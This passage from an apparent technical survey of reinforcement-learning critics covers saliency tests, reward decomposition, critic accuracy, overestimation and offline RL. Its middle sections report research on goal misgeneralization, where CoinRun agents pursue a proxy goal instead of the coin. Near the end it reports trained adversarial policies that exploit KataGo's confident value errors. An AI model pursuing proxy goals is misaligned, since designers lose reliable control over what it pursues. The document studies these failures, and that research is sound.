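The two researchers' ratings were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75 per cent. They could also partly guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, it poses a problem for *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applied attribution methods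 to five CoinRun agents trained on only ten levels.

### Testing explanations drawn from saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims that other researchers had made about agents on the basis of saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game itself.

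- In Breakout, a tunnel through the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers shifted or mirrored the bricks, the pattern did not move with the tunnel.
- In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was salient. Changing the score made the agent play worse, by amounts that depended on the kind of change, while the saliency maps stayed much the same.
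- Nearby enemies in Amidar looked more salient than distant ones, but measurements showed no substantial link between saliency and distance, and moving the enemies had almost no effect.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. The Breakout result is evidence only against the agent having a general concept of tunnels. The original tunnel's pixels may still have affected the output in the original frame.

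Later work gives little reason to change this verdict. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two earlier studies that had analysed saliency in such agents systematically and quantitatively. The maps are also hard to evaluate. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of medical imaging, notes that the results can depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

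Another difficulty is deciding which output a map should explain. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour and the prediction of that outcome. A map of a critic explains only the prediction. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each output of a Q-learning agent combines the value of the state with the value of the action. A feature that raises Q equally for all actions can dominate the map without affecting the agent's choice.

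### Editing the network

If a hidden direction carries information about buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without harming its other abilities. Hilton and colleagues tested this by changing the next layer's weights so that it ignored the chosen direction. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed | Original agent, invisible buzzsaws |
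|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

Both edits mainly increased the intended kind of failure. The second edit also increased failures from right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The buzzsaw edit was incomplete. It caused only about two fifths as many extra buzzsaw failures as making buzzsaws invisible did (last column), so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

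The experiment shows that a feature found by reading the critic also affects the agent's behaviour. The edited layer feeds both the actor and the critic, so the edit removed the information from both, and the experiment does not show whether the value estimate itself affects behaviour.

### Reward decomposition

A designer can also make a critic easier to read by splitting its estimate before training. In reward decomposition, each component of the reward, such as fuel use or a safe landing, gets its own output head. Expected returns add up, so the total action value is the sum of the components:

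Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) explain an agent's choice between two actions by subtracting one action's value from the other's for each reward component. Suppose firing a lander's engine scores 6 points better than coasting on speed and 1 point better on crash risk, but 4 points worse on fuel. The speed advantage alone outweighs the fuel disadvantage, so it is enough to explain why the agent fires the engine.

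This works only if every head predicts its own part of the reward based on what the whole agent will do. An earlier method, HRA, trained each head as if the agent would maximize that head's part of the reward alone. In a small grid world, the HRA agent stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its gold head predicted that the agent could still fetch some gold, its treasure head predicted that it could still take the treasure, and the total value included both rewards. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every head using the action with the highest total value. They prove that the heads converge to the correct values if the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action and tries each pair often enough.

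Researchers trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft and found that shaping bonuses, such as those for low speed, accounted for most of the difference in estimated value between actions. The rewards for landing and the penalties for crashing contributed little. Potential-based shaping shifts the values of all actions in a state equally, so it could not produce this result if the value heads were accurate. Either the bonuses were not potential-based or the heads were inaccurate.

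When an agent's reward is decomposed, a component can have a large value but almost no influence on the agent's choice if the agent receives it whatever it does. Looking at the type of reward an agent seeks to maximize may therefore not be enough to understand its choice, although *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that it is. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) measure a component's influence by removing it from the sum and checking how far the preferred action shifts. Their agents have a separate actor, so the measure shows how a component affects the actor during training.

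Researchers can also divide an estimate by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits Q into the rewards expected at each future step. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines this split with reward components to show when each component is expected.

Reward decomposition can separate only the components that the designer rewards separately. CoinRun's only reward is for the coin, so a decomposed critic would still have one head. The label on that head would not show whether its estimate tracked the coin or the wall beside it.

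## When the critic and the policy point to different goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested whether a CoinRun critic tracks the coin or the wall beside it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they moved the coin, then made the wall passable, and compared the critic's output with where the agent went.

### Moving the coin

The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The actor and critic shared a convolutional body. After training, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still got past obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

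Armstrong and colleagues repeated the training and counted coins. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin, slightly more than the 55.50 per cent collected by a script that only moves right and jumps or ducks at random. Many coins lie on the script's path, and the gap plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

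To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues ran it on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference at any stage. Heat maps of the critic's gradient highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, although the researchers caution that the maps alone do not rule out the coin having some effect.

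A critic that ignores the coin predicts reward incorrectly, whatever goal the actor pursues. If the coin is gone, standing at the end wall earns no reward. A coin on the path ahead should also raise the value estimate, even for an agent that only runs right, because it picks up more than half of the coins in passing.

Not every CoinRun critic makes this error. The agent in *Understanding RL Vision* also trained with the coin at the end of every level, yet its critic's estimate rose when the network detected a coin. That agent had a different network and trained for ten times as many steps. When two features always appear together in training, the training levels evidently don't determine which one a critic will track, so a researcher has to test each agent.

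### Opening the wall

"The end of the level" is ambiguous because the agent could be heading for the wall or just heading right. Langosco and colleagues therefore replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. In the episode they plot, the critic's output peaked at about step 35, when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. But the agent continued through the wall, as it did in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

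Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor learned the proxy "move right" while the critic learned "move to the wall". An agent that steered towards the critic's highest output would have stopped at the wall, or turned back after passing it. They add that such a mismatch could make an agent pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

### Two simpler explanations

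The critic may be wrong beyond the end wall because no training episode included any space there, so its output is an extrapolation. That output may fall because the wall is no longer ahead, or just because the image is unfamiliar, so the fall is weak evidence about what the critic tracks.

The coin comparison stands up better to this objection, because an image of the level's end with the coin missing is only slightly unfamiliar and the pattern held across a large sample of images. This critic's estimate seems to track the end of the level, but calling that a goal of the critic is harder to justify. In training, standing at the wall meant that a reward was about to arrive, and the critic learned to forecast it. The forecast conflicted with the actor's behaviour only when the researchers changed the wall, because until then running right led to the wall and the wall meant reward.

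The actor may also have no goal, only a habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues use a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that is meant to exclude such cases. Under this definition, a path counts as goal-directed if it is more probable given an agent trying to reach some goal than given a "device" following a fixed rule from observations to actions.

They tried this on scripted paths in a small grid world. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 for an agent when the path led from a random start to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the path wandered at random until it met a memorized route. But the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the CoinRun agent has to be judged informally.

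The CoinRun agent does more than press right. It gets past enemies and obstacles in levels it has never seen, and Armstrong and colleagues show a level in which it stays on the left, away from a group of monsters. But CoinRun levels run from left to right, so "move right when it's safe" and "get as far right as possible" nearly always lead to the same action. An agent following either one would go through a permeable wall. It would also jump against a solid wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, as the agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues did in one level. The two would lead to different actions in a level where the only way right begins with a long detour to the left.

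In a maze experiment that comes closer to such a test, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere in new mazes, the agents still went to that corner, taking routes that a habit of moving in one direction could hardly produce. This is better evidence of a goal, but the researchers compared the actor and critic only in CoinRun.

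So the experiment can't fully support the claim that "the actor pursues moving right." The practical result doesn't depend on that claim. Anyone who assumed the agent was heading for the place where the critic's value estimate peaked would have predicted that it would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times.

### Why the actor and critic can come apart

PPO's loss has no term that compares the actor with the critic. The critic's estimates affect the actor only through the advantages of actions the agent took in training. No training episode continued past the end wall, so these advantages never trained the actor to stop there rather than walk through. After training, the actor runs without the critic, so nothing corrects a disagreement that appears later.

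Even when the actor and critic share a network body, their output layers can rely on different features. The actor in CoinRun could get most actions right by adding a constant to its score for moving right, which requires no coin or wall detector, and using the image only to deal with hazards.

The critic can't output the same value for every state, because states differ in value. Discounting explains little of the difference. With the γ of 0.999 used here, a coin 35 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999³⁵ = 9.66, compared with 10 for a coin the agent is about to touch. Most of a large difference must come from the risk of dying or getting stuck on the way, or from error. A critic that estimates this risk needs information about how much of the level is left, and in training the end wall is a large and perfectly reliable sign that almost none is left.

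*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives an example in which the critic and the policy need different information. In Ninja, a game from the same collection as CoinRun, two levels open with the same arrangement of objects, and the best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. If γ is 0.999, the reward of 10 at the end makes the two opening states worth 9.76 and 9.51. The openings differ visibly only in details such as the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one. A critic can reduce its error by learning that black backgrounds are worth more, but this doesn't help the policy choose an action.

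An agent trained on 200 levels seemed to memorize level lengths. Its value estimate rose almost linearly over a Ninja episode, although a single screen doesn't show how far away the goal is. An agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't show this pattern. Raileanu and Fergus also found that agents with larger critic errors did better on new levels, which they take as a sign that accurate values make a shared network overfit. The correlation only weakly supports this, because they varied the number of training levels, which could have independently raised both critic error and performance on new levels.

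A further experiment is stronger evidence for their claim. They gave the actor and critic separate networks and trained the actor's network to predict either values or advantages as a side task. Predicting advantages led to better results on new levels in the four games they compared. An advantage compares actions, so it depends less on the length of the level than a value does.

### What separate networks learn

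Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured what the policy and the critic each learn when they have separate networks. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows the change in mutual information relative to a shared network for PPO agents trained on Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes CoinRun and Ninja.

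| What the features carry information about | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

An invented example explains most of this pattern. An agent on an assembly line must accept good parts and reject defective ones. The actor needs information only about whether the current part is defective, but the value under a perfect policy depends only on how many parts are left. Features with just enough information to predict that value don't show whether a part is defective, so an actor with only those features would do best to reject every part. A shared network has to hold both kinds of information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent overview, warns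 that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared features may suit prediction but work poorly for the actor.

The 37 per cent rise in the actor's value information is surprising, because the critic's loss no longer changes the actor's network. Garcin and colleagues found that the observations themselves contained more information about value, while the fraction of it that the actor's features retained had not changed significantly. Their explanation is that the critic, through the advantages, biases the policy towards situations that are informative for the critic's own task.

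Even if an actor doesn't compute value, a researcher could decode value from its activations with a probe, because the agent visits screens that reveal the value. Comparing the probe with one trained on the raw observations would help detect this.

It is less clear whether separation helps an agent. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which fully separate networks learned far worse than a shared one, and they designed their side task to make up for the loss. Garcin and colleagues found that PPO with separate networks scored better on both training and new levels, and beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. The results probably depend on implementation details. Both groups agree, however, that actors and critics benefit from different information.

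### How accurate PPO critics are

The CoinRun critic went wrong in altered levels, but critics can also be inaccurate in the situations they trained on. (A later section discusses why value estimates fail in unfamiliar situations.) In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested the critics of agents that controlled simulated walking robots. The critics predicted their training targets with small errors, even for states held out from training. But in a task called Walker2d, their estimates differed from the actual returns by about 50 per cent.

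Both findings can be true because the targets depend partly on the critic's own earlier estimates. Suppose the critic gives a value of 5 to every state in a long stretch without rewards, where the true value is 10, and γ is close to 1. The targets within the stretch are also close to 5, so the TD errors are close to 0 and the critic appears accurate. The error shows only when updates carry information about the rewards at the end back through the stretch. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the values are accurate.

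Such a critic is still a useful baseline. Without one, the agents reached almost ten times less reward. Successful training therefore doesn't show that an agent's critic is accurate.

Language models allow a more direct check, because a researcher can return to any point in an answer and let the model continue from there. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter model learning to solve competition mathematics problems. At each reasoning step they sampled 256 continuations and estimated the true value as the fraction that reached the correct answer, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

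The critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference in at most about 65 per cent of cases, and in far fewer early in training. It often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a correct answer, and low values to ones that almost always did. Its errors grew as a solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the opening steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, but that later steps vary too much for this.

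They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than random guessing, which would be right one time in five. Estimates from a few sampled continuations picked out the best step with high accuracy, so the steps differed enough in their chance of success to identify the best one, even if most reasoning steps barely change that chance.

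The same critics looked well trained by a standard measure. Their explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that their estimates account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9. But that measure pools all problems, so a critic can score well if it distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't distinguish a good next step from a bad one. This is consistent with the "value flattening" that later work reported. It also limits what a reader can conclude from a plot of a language model's critic over a single answer, since a dip at one sentence may mean nothing.

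Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with averages over sampled continuations and left the rest of PPO unchanged. The models reached PPO's best accuracy in fewer updates and less time, then exceeded it. So the critic's poor value estimates had held training back, although PPO had still produced a working model with them. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, so critics for larger models may well be better.

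### One value function, several policies

Even a good value function doesn't fix what the agent will do, because a training method still has to turn it into a policy. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, makes this step easy to study. A researcher can train the value function first, freeze it, and then derive different policies from it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared three ways to do so:

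- Weighted imitation copies the recorded actions, and gives more weight to those with a high advantage.
- A constrained policy gradient adjusts the policy towards actions with a higher Q, with a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour.
- Sampling draws several actions from a policy that imitates the records and takes the one with the highest Q.

On a simulated running robot, with values learned by the same simple TD method, weighted imitation scored 78 on average, the policy gradient 131 and sampling 89. The policy gradient did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. How the policy was extracted from the values often mattered more than how the values were learned. Agents with the same kind of value function, trained on the same data, can therefore behave quite differently.

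Park and colleagues also found that the policies were often close to optimal in states like the recorded ones and failed mainly in new states that they reached when acting. Using the same value function to adjust the policy during the test improved the results, so the value function held useful information about new situations that the policy had not learned. In CoinRun, by contrast, the critic's output in the altered levels would have been a poor guide to reaching the coin. When an actor and critic disagree off-distribution, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is closer to the designer's intention.

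### Contradictions in AlphaZero-style agents

In AlphaZero the value network helps to choose each move, so one might expect its estimates to match the policy more closely. The network has two outputs, a set of move probabilities p and a value v. Apart from a penalty on large weights, its loss is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where z is the result of the game and π(a) is the probability that the tree search gave to move a. One term trains the value and the other trains the move probabilities. As in PPO, no term requires them to be consistent.

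Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained small AlphaZero agents on games simple enough to have known solutions. In Tic-Tac-Toe, they could check every legal position. The agent played optimally, yet in some positions its move probabilities favoured a winning move while its value output predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions the agent had rarely or never seen in training.

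To find such positions in larger games, the researchers forced a trained agent to play the move it considered worst, over 100,000 games against itself. They found 10,241 endgame positions with large value errors in 4-by-4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. Because they selected these positions for their errors, the counts don't show how often the value output is wrong in normal play.

Grupen and colleagues also measured the disagreement with a single number. They converted the value of the position after each move into a move probability proportional to e raised to that value, then calculated how far the agent's policy diverged from these probabilities (the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical). The average was 1.41 for the selected 4-by-4 positions and 0.975 for the selected Connect Four positions.

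These figures exaggerate the contradiction. Suppose one move wins, with a value of 1, and three lose, with a value of −1. Even if all four values are right, the formula gives the winning move a probability of only 0.71, so an agent that always plays it has a divergence of 0.34. If the only two moves both win and the agent always picks the same one, the divergence is 0.69, although nothing is wrong. This may partly explain the high divergence of agents that trained from random positions and had almost no large value errors. The positions where the agent finds the winning move but predicts a loss are more convincing evidence of a contradiction.

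The disagreement shrank when Grupen and colleagues changed the training so that agents sometimes chose moves by search, as usual, and sometimes by the value of the position each move led to. In Tic-Tac-Toe, this cut the average divergence by about half. Designers can therefore train for agreement between policy and value, but standard AlphaZero training doesn't guarantee it.

Tree search hides these errors because it looks several moves ahead and often reaches positions where the game is over and the rules, not the network, determine the result. It then averages the values below each candidate move. These averages, and how often the search visited each move, are a better guide to what the agent will play than the network's value for the current position, which can be badly wrong without affecting the choice.

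## Why value estimates fail outside the training distribution

When the CoinRun agent walked through a permeable wall, its critic had to estimate the value of a place that appeared in no training level. Training fits a network's output to the data it has. On other inputs, the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Arjovsky (2019) notes in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that no method can solve this problem without assumptions about the task. All learned predictors have this weakness, but the way agents learn values can also make the errors larger and bias the estimates upwards.

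### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose four actions are all worth exactly 0, and the agent's estimates contain independent errors from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each estimate is right on average, but a Q-learning agent uses the highest of the four, which averages about 1.03 because it is the estimate with the highest error. This is called maximization bias, and it usually grows with the number of actions. In this example, the average would be 0.56 with two actions and 1.54 with ten.

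*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that overestimation does not require normal or independent errors. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With four actions and C = 1, this minimum is 0.58, which occurs when three estimates are 0.58 too high and the fourth is 1.73 too low.

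Overestimation can occur even without random noise. In one demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues made ten actions equally valuable in each state, then fitted a curve for each action to exact values at a few states. The states used for fitting differed slightly between actions, so the curves differed, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves passed through all the data points but were less accurate between them, which made the overestimate larger.

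A uniform overestimate does no harm because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN, a Q-learning agent with a deep network, on 49 Atari games, comparing its value estimates with the discounted rewards its best policy collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. It played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell as its estimates grew enormously.

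Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates with different errors. It chooses the action with one set and takes that action's value from the other. Since the second set's errors did not affect the choice, its estimate for the chosen action averages 0 in the four-action example. Double DQN does this without an extra network. It chooses the action with the current network and takes the value from an older copy, which DQN already keeps for computing its training targets. This raised the median score from 93.5 to 114.7, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that the remedy is only partial, because the two networks are briefly identical whenever the agent refreshes the older copy, and the method is then ordinary Q-learning.

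### How errors spread to earlier states

Q-learning's training target is the reward plus the discounted highest estimate for the next state. Training on the agent's own estimates for later states is called bootstrapping, and it passes errors back to earlier states. If the highest estimate in the four-action state is 1.03 too high and γ is 0.9, the target for the step leading there is 0.93 too high, and the target for the step before that is 0.83 too high.

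Errors from many states add up, even though the effect of each one fades with distance. Suppose an environment has no rewards, so all four actions in every state are worth 0. Suppose also that each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with variance 1 that training never removes. The largest of four such errors averages 1.03, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the average overestimate b satisfies b = 1.03 + 0.9b, which gives b = 10.3. With γ = 0.99, it is 103. This is an extreme case, because real errors are partly correlated and shrink as data accumulate.

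Errors that have spread barely show in the training loss, as with the critics that Ilyas and colleagues tested. They also make a value trace harder to interpret, because a rise in value long before the agent reaches an object may come from a mistaken estimate at the object itself.

A PPO critic estimates the value of the policy's behavior without maximizing over actions, so it avoids the first problem in this form, though its targets usually still bootstrap. Actor-critic methods that train the actor to maximize a learned Q-function have both problems, because training pushes the actor toward actions whose values the critic overestimates.

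### Actions missing from the data

Offline agents, which learn from fixed records, also can't test their value estimates for actions missing from those records. In the corridor where reaching cell 4 earns 1, suppose the records contain only moves to the right. Moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.9, but the network also outputs a value for moving left, say 1.4, and the records contain no data to correct it. The target for moving right from cell 1 uses the larger value, so it becomes 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 instead of 0.81, and the target for cell 0 becomes 1.13 instead of 0.73. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. An agent that could act would try moving left and discover the mistake. Someone reading the estimates could also catch it in this case, because no true value in the corridor exceeds 1.

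Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and learned at the same time from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions. Its value estimates were stable, while the other agent's diverged and that agent performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps recorded from an expert. It soon preferred actions the expert hadn't taken, because its network had extrapolated high values for them, and it failed to learn the task.

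Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimated value favors actions whose values are overestimated. Batch-constrained learning therefore limits which actions the agent can consider. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, recorded data give exact values for a policy under every possible reward if and only if the policy takes only state-action pairs that appear in the data. Their algorithm, BCQ, approximates this condition. A generative model proposes actions similar to the recorded ones, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated Q-value.

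In the corridor, moving left would never be a candidate, so the target for cell 1 would stay at 0.81. BCQ's estimates on Hopper were stable, and *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports the same for the best-performing offline algorithms on several Atari games. But a batch-constrained value describes the best policy that the records support, so it would be the same even if moving left from cell 2 led to a large reward.

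The constraint also addresses only part of the problem. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the targets in offline training use only recorded states, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. Once the trained agent acts, or a researcher moves a coin, the states can be unfamiliar too.

### Deliberately low estimates

Some methods leave the errors in place and lower the estimates to compensate. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced clipped double Q-learning, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. Other methods take the minimum over a larger ensemble of critics. The table shows how these choices affect the estimate when every action has a true value of 0 and all errors are independent with variance 1.

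| How the agent computes the estimate | Average result |
|---|---|
| One critic, highest of four actions | 1.03 |
| One critic chooses among four actions, a second supplies the value | 0 |
| One critic chooses among four actions, the lower of two critics' values counts | −0.13 |
| Lower of two critics, one fixed action | −0.56 |
| Lowest of ten critics, one fixed action | −1.54 |

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates reduces the value by an amount that depends on how much the critics disagree. If their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, it lowers the estimate by 0.06 on average, and if the standard deviation is 2, by 1.13. Two states with the same expected reward therefore get different estimates when the critics have had more training data for one of them. This helps training by steering the agent towards familiar states, but it also means that a falling value may reflect either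 a lower expected reward or a lack of data.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss. In its basic actor-critic form, the penalty lowers Q for actions the policy favours and raises it for actions in the records. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the usual training error anchors the recorded actions, so the penalty should mostly lower the others. If we ignore sampling error, each update shifts the estimate for action a in state s by

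−α (π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

where π(a | s) is the policy's probability of the action, β(a | s) is its frequency in the records and α is the weight of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.1, the records go right 90 per cent of the time and left 10 per cent, and the policy chooses each half the time. The estimate for right then rises by 0.04 and the estimate for left falls by 0.40. Averaged over the policy's choices, the state's value falls by 0.18.

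Kumar and colleagues prove that this average is, with high probability, at or below the policy's true value if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, and in the example the estimate for the action "right" is too high. According to *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the gap grows with a measure of how far the policy departs from the records, and disappears if the policy matches them exactly. Bootstrapping also adds up these gaps, so a gap of 0.18 in every state would total 1.8 at γ = 0.9.

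A deliberately pessimistic estimate is therefore a biased measure of expected reward, and it can even reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the episode ends after this one choice, and the true values are 1.2 for left and 0.9 for right. The penalized critic gives 0.80 for left and 0.94 for right. This reversal comes entirely from how often each action appears in the recorded data, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent has learned to expect more reward from going right.

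*Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes the minimum over an ensemble of critics. It notes that the size of raw Q values varies greatly between states and environments, and it subtracts their average within each state before using them. A reader can do the same to compare actions within one state, though this comparison would still be misleading in the CQL example.

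### KataGo's confident mistakes

Extensive training doesn't prevent large errors. KataGo, an open-source Go program of the AlphaZero type, is far stronger than any human. Its value head estimates the probability of winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo. These opponents could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

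The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, stray enemy stones left on the board can cost a player the surrounding territory, so passing before capturing them was a blunder. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three (1.2 per cent), yet after its last move its value head always gave it more than a 99.5 per cent chance of winning. On average, KataGo predicted that it would win by about 134 points, one move before it lost by 86.

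The attacker's own value head predicted that the attacker would win 98.6 per cent of the time, and the actual rate was 98.8. A network of this kind can therefore evaluate these positions accurately if it has trained on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo failed because the games were so unlike its self-play games.

When the researchers prohibited early passing, the first attacker lost every game, so they trained another. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a closed loop of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. Yet the attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo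 bot on a public server.

KataGo lost to the loop attack less often when it searched more. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits, already a superhuman level, it lost 97.3 per cent of games. It lost 82 per cent with 1 million visits and 72 per cent with 10 million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each.

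Search corrects a bad value estimate if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. If it stops sooner, it relies on the same network's values for other positions with the same loop. Wang and colleagues took ten decisive positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion. The attacker that had trained against deeper search had apparently learned to set up captures that took more moves. Its captures came about 8.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with 6.4 for an earlier version of the attacker.

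In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The defended program used 65,536 visits per move in every game in the table.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers added positions from known attacks to its training | 56% |
| Researchers alternated between training an attacker and retraining the program, nine times | 42% |
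| Researchers trained a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against the attacks used in training. KataGo learned to beat the original loop attacker, for example, but lost to new attackers that varied the size of the loop or the stones inside it. Human players hardly notice these differences. Training on corrected examples evidently fixed KataGo's judgement of those examples and similar ones without teaching it what makes a loop vulnerable.

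The defences made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker against the program from the nine-round defence. The attacker won 81 per cent of games when the program used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The transformer result suggests that the weakness doesn't come from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use. Training by self-play is a likely cause, since an agent that plays only itself rarely meets strategies it wouldn't choose.

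### Calibration and uncertainty

Value estimates are calibrated if the average return from states with a given estimate equals that estimate. KataGo could be well calibrated over ordinary games and still misjudge loops completely. If one in every 10,000 positions with an estimate of 99 per cent contained a doomed loop, the win rate for those positions would fall by only about 0.01 percentage points.

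A calibrated critic can also make large errors that cancel out. If it gives 0.6 to two equally common states, one worth 0.9 and the other 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated but wrong about both. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version of calibration based on TD errors, which should average zero among states with the same estimate. Its method adjusts a trained critic's values to meet this condition. This can correct a group of estimates that is too high on average, but it can't separate the two states in the example, because the adjustment depends only on the original estimate, which is 0.6 for both.

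In language models, poor calibration distorts the training signal. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, but its critic estimates 0.7. With γ = λ = 1, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.3 and a wrong one gets −0.7, instead of 0.5 and −0.5. *Start Classifying* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by training the critic to assign probabilities to a set of value ranges rather than predict a single number. The actor's training still uses one number computed from those probabilities. Someone studying the critic could inspect the whole distribution, but a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that the situation is unlike the training data. An accurate critic also produces a wide spread when success and failure are equally likely, even in situations that were common in training.

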